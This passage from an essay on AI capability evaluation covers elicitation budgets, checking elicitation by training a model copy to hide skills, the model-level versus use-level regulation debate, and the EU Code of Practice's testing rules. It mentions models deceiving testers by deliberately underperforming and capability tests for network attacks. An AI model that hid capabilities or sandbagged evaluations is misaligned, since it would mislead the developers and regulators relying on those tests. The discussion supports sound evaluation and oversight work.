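The developer should keep 50 hours to check its elicitation, because it doesn't know that the elicitation has a 90% chance of success. Colleagues could train a copy of the model to hide ten harmless skills, and the elicitation team could try to recover them with the methods it had just built. Recovering nine of the ten would be weak evidence, since the true recovery rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. Planted skills may also be easier to recover than natural ones. But if the team recovered only three, the developer would know not to trust the negative result.

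The developer can reduce the work of elicitation by not testing every version of the harness on every task. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) tests a method that tries each candidate harness on a few informative items and then compares the finalists on a shared set. On four benchmarks, the method gave competitive results with about half the evaluations of the full procedure. It mainly reduces computing rather than experts' time, but the result also suggests using quick feedback during the search and leaving careful measurement until the end. The final items should be new to the team, because otherwise the team will have tuned the harness to them.

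The two plans also differ in what happens if the model succeeds early. If it breaks into a test network on the second day, the developer can stop trying to rule the capability out and use the remaining hours to learn how often it succeeds and at what cost. The product comparison would have to continue after one good summary, because a single success wouldn't settle it.

A developer shouldn't reuse failures in the product comparison as evidence of safety, because each job got only 25 hours of elicitation. Burden warns that flawed evaluations can make people too confident that a model lacks an unwanted characteristic. To avoid this, the developer could report, for example, that the model succeeded in none of 400 attempts at 40 tasks, after 600 hours of elicitation that recovered nine of ten planted skills. Readers who think attackers will work harder than that can discount the result, but they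 would have no basis for doing so if the developer reported only that the model can't attack networks.

### Whether to test models or uses

The test for network attacks takes place before any customer has chosen a use for the model. Wang and colleagues think regulators should rarely rely on such tests and instead set rules for uses and their impacts. Their best argument is that harm comes from the combination of a model, its users, an institution and a purpose, and most of these are missing from a laboratory. The same model can write children's stories, where the main concern is unsuitable content; draft legal documents, where it is invented facts and leaks of clients' information; and screen tenants, where it is discrimination. A single test can't cover all of these in useful detail, but the people who already oversee housing or legal practice know what to look for in their own field.

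A rule for all models tends to rely on properties they all share, such as size or the computing power used in training. Wang and colleagues call the results broad but shallow. A threshold on computing power could cover a harmless climate model and miss a program for spreading misinformation that was trained with little.

Companies can also design around technical rules. The EU's law on genetically modified crops covered those altered with recombinant DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. According to Wang and colleagues, these methods may carry similar or greater risks.

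The opposing argument is that some capabilities have to be known before anyone chooses a use. A rule about uses needs somebody to declare the use and answer for it, and a person planning an attack won't do either. By the time the use is visible, the harm may be irreversible. Innocent uses may also go undeclared, as when a patient's daughter asks about two drugs and no hospital department chose that use. A general chatbot also has so many uses that regulating them separately brings back the problem of listing them.

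Wang and colleagues acknowledge that technical rules allow regulators to act before a harmful system is deployed, and that this matters when the damage could be catastrophic or irreversible. They would allow such rules under three conditions: rules about uses are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question; the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself; and the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

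Those conditions strongly support testing a model's ability to help with biological weapons, but they give little support to a model-level test of its legal advice. Wang and colleagues count capability benchmarks as technical proxies, along with computing power, but a direct test of hacking measures something much closer to the harm than computing power does. Their objection about prediction still applies, because a model that breaks into a test network may fail against a real one with staff watching. But a false alarm typically leads to a delay or some extra safeguards, while a missed capability may cause harm that nobody can undo. Even a test that predicts fairly poorly can therefore be worth running before release, though the hospital still has to test its own use of the model.

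### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act regulates both, with rules for particular high-risk uses and separate obligations for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet those obligations, and its safety and security chapter covers testing. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, also from the Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. The chairs who led the drafting expected the safety obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement was due to start a year later, according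 to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The chapter deals with "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks from the most advanced models. Signatories must always consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others.

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to include open-ended testing in their evaluations to improve their understanding of each systemic risk, "with a view to identifying unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". It doesn't set a minimum number of hours, specify a method, or require an estimate of what the search may have missed. Because the requirement is tied to systemic risks, a search for new ways to manipulate people would meet it, but signatories don't have to find out whether a model can play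 chess or spot forged prescriptions.

Appendix 3.2 is more specific about elicitation. Signatories must use "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", with techniques that minimise the risk of underestimating the model and the risk that it deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. The appendix lists examples, including more computing power during the test, better tools and harnesses, prompt engineering and fine-tuning. It also sets two minimum standards:

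- The testers must match the elicitation capabilities of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study.
- They must match the expected context of use, for example with equivalent harnesses and tools. This includes the products that the company is planning or considering, and in some cases those in which others already use similar models.

The second standard brings some of Wang and colleagues' concerns into model testing. The chapter applies to models, not whole AI systems, but a company that plans to sell its model as a coding agent can't test it only as a chatbot.

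These requirements apply to the full assessment that signatories must carry out at least before release, not to lighter tests during development. For most risks and methods, the code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for designing, running and analysing an evaluation. Six people working eight-hour days could do nearly all of the 1,000-hour programme in that time. The testers must also have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, engineers to fix bugs that lower the scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. In most cases, qualified outsiders must run evaluations too.

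The code sensibly requires a company to leave a safety margin for under-elicitation, among other uncertainties, when it judges whether a risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. A company that checked its elicitation against planted skills would at least have a number to base the margin on.

The company must then send the EU's AI Office a report on how it ran and scored the tests and how it elicited the model's capabilities. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a fault in the harness spoiled 10% of the attempts, five samples would have only a 41% chance of including a spoiled one, while 30 would have a 96% chance. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and probably should whenever a company reports that its model failed.

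Published test results from 2025 meet some of these requirements more clearly than others. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the elicitation requirement with what developers reported about eight models. It notes that Anthropic used flexible token limits in hacking tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported "pass@5" results for tests related to biological and other weapons. Pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds, so a model with a 20% chance of solving each task per attempt would score about 67%. Both choices fit the code's first example, more computing power during the test. But extra tokens and attempts don't show that the testers matched a skilled attacker, who might also fine-tune a model or build better tools.

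OpenAI's tests of specially trained versions of gpt-oss came closer to that standard, but they covered two dangers that OpenAI had named in advance, so they don't meet the code's separate requirement for open-ended testing.
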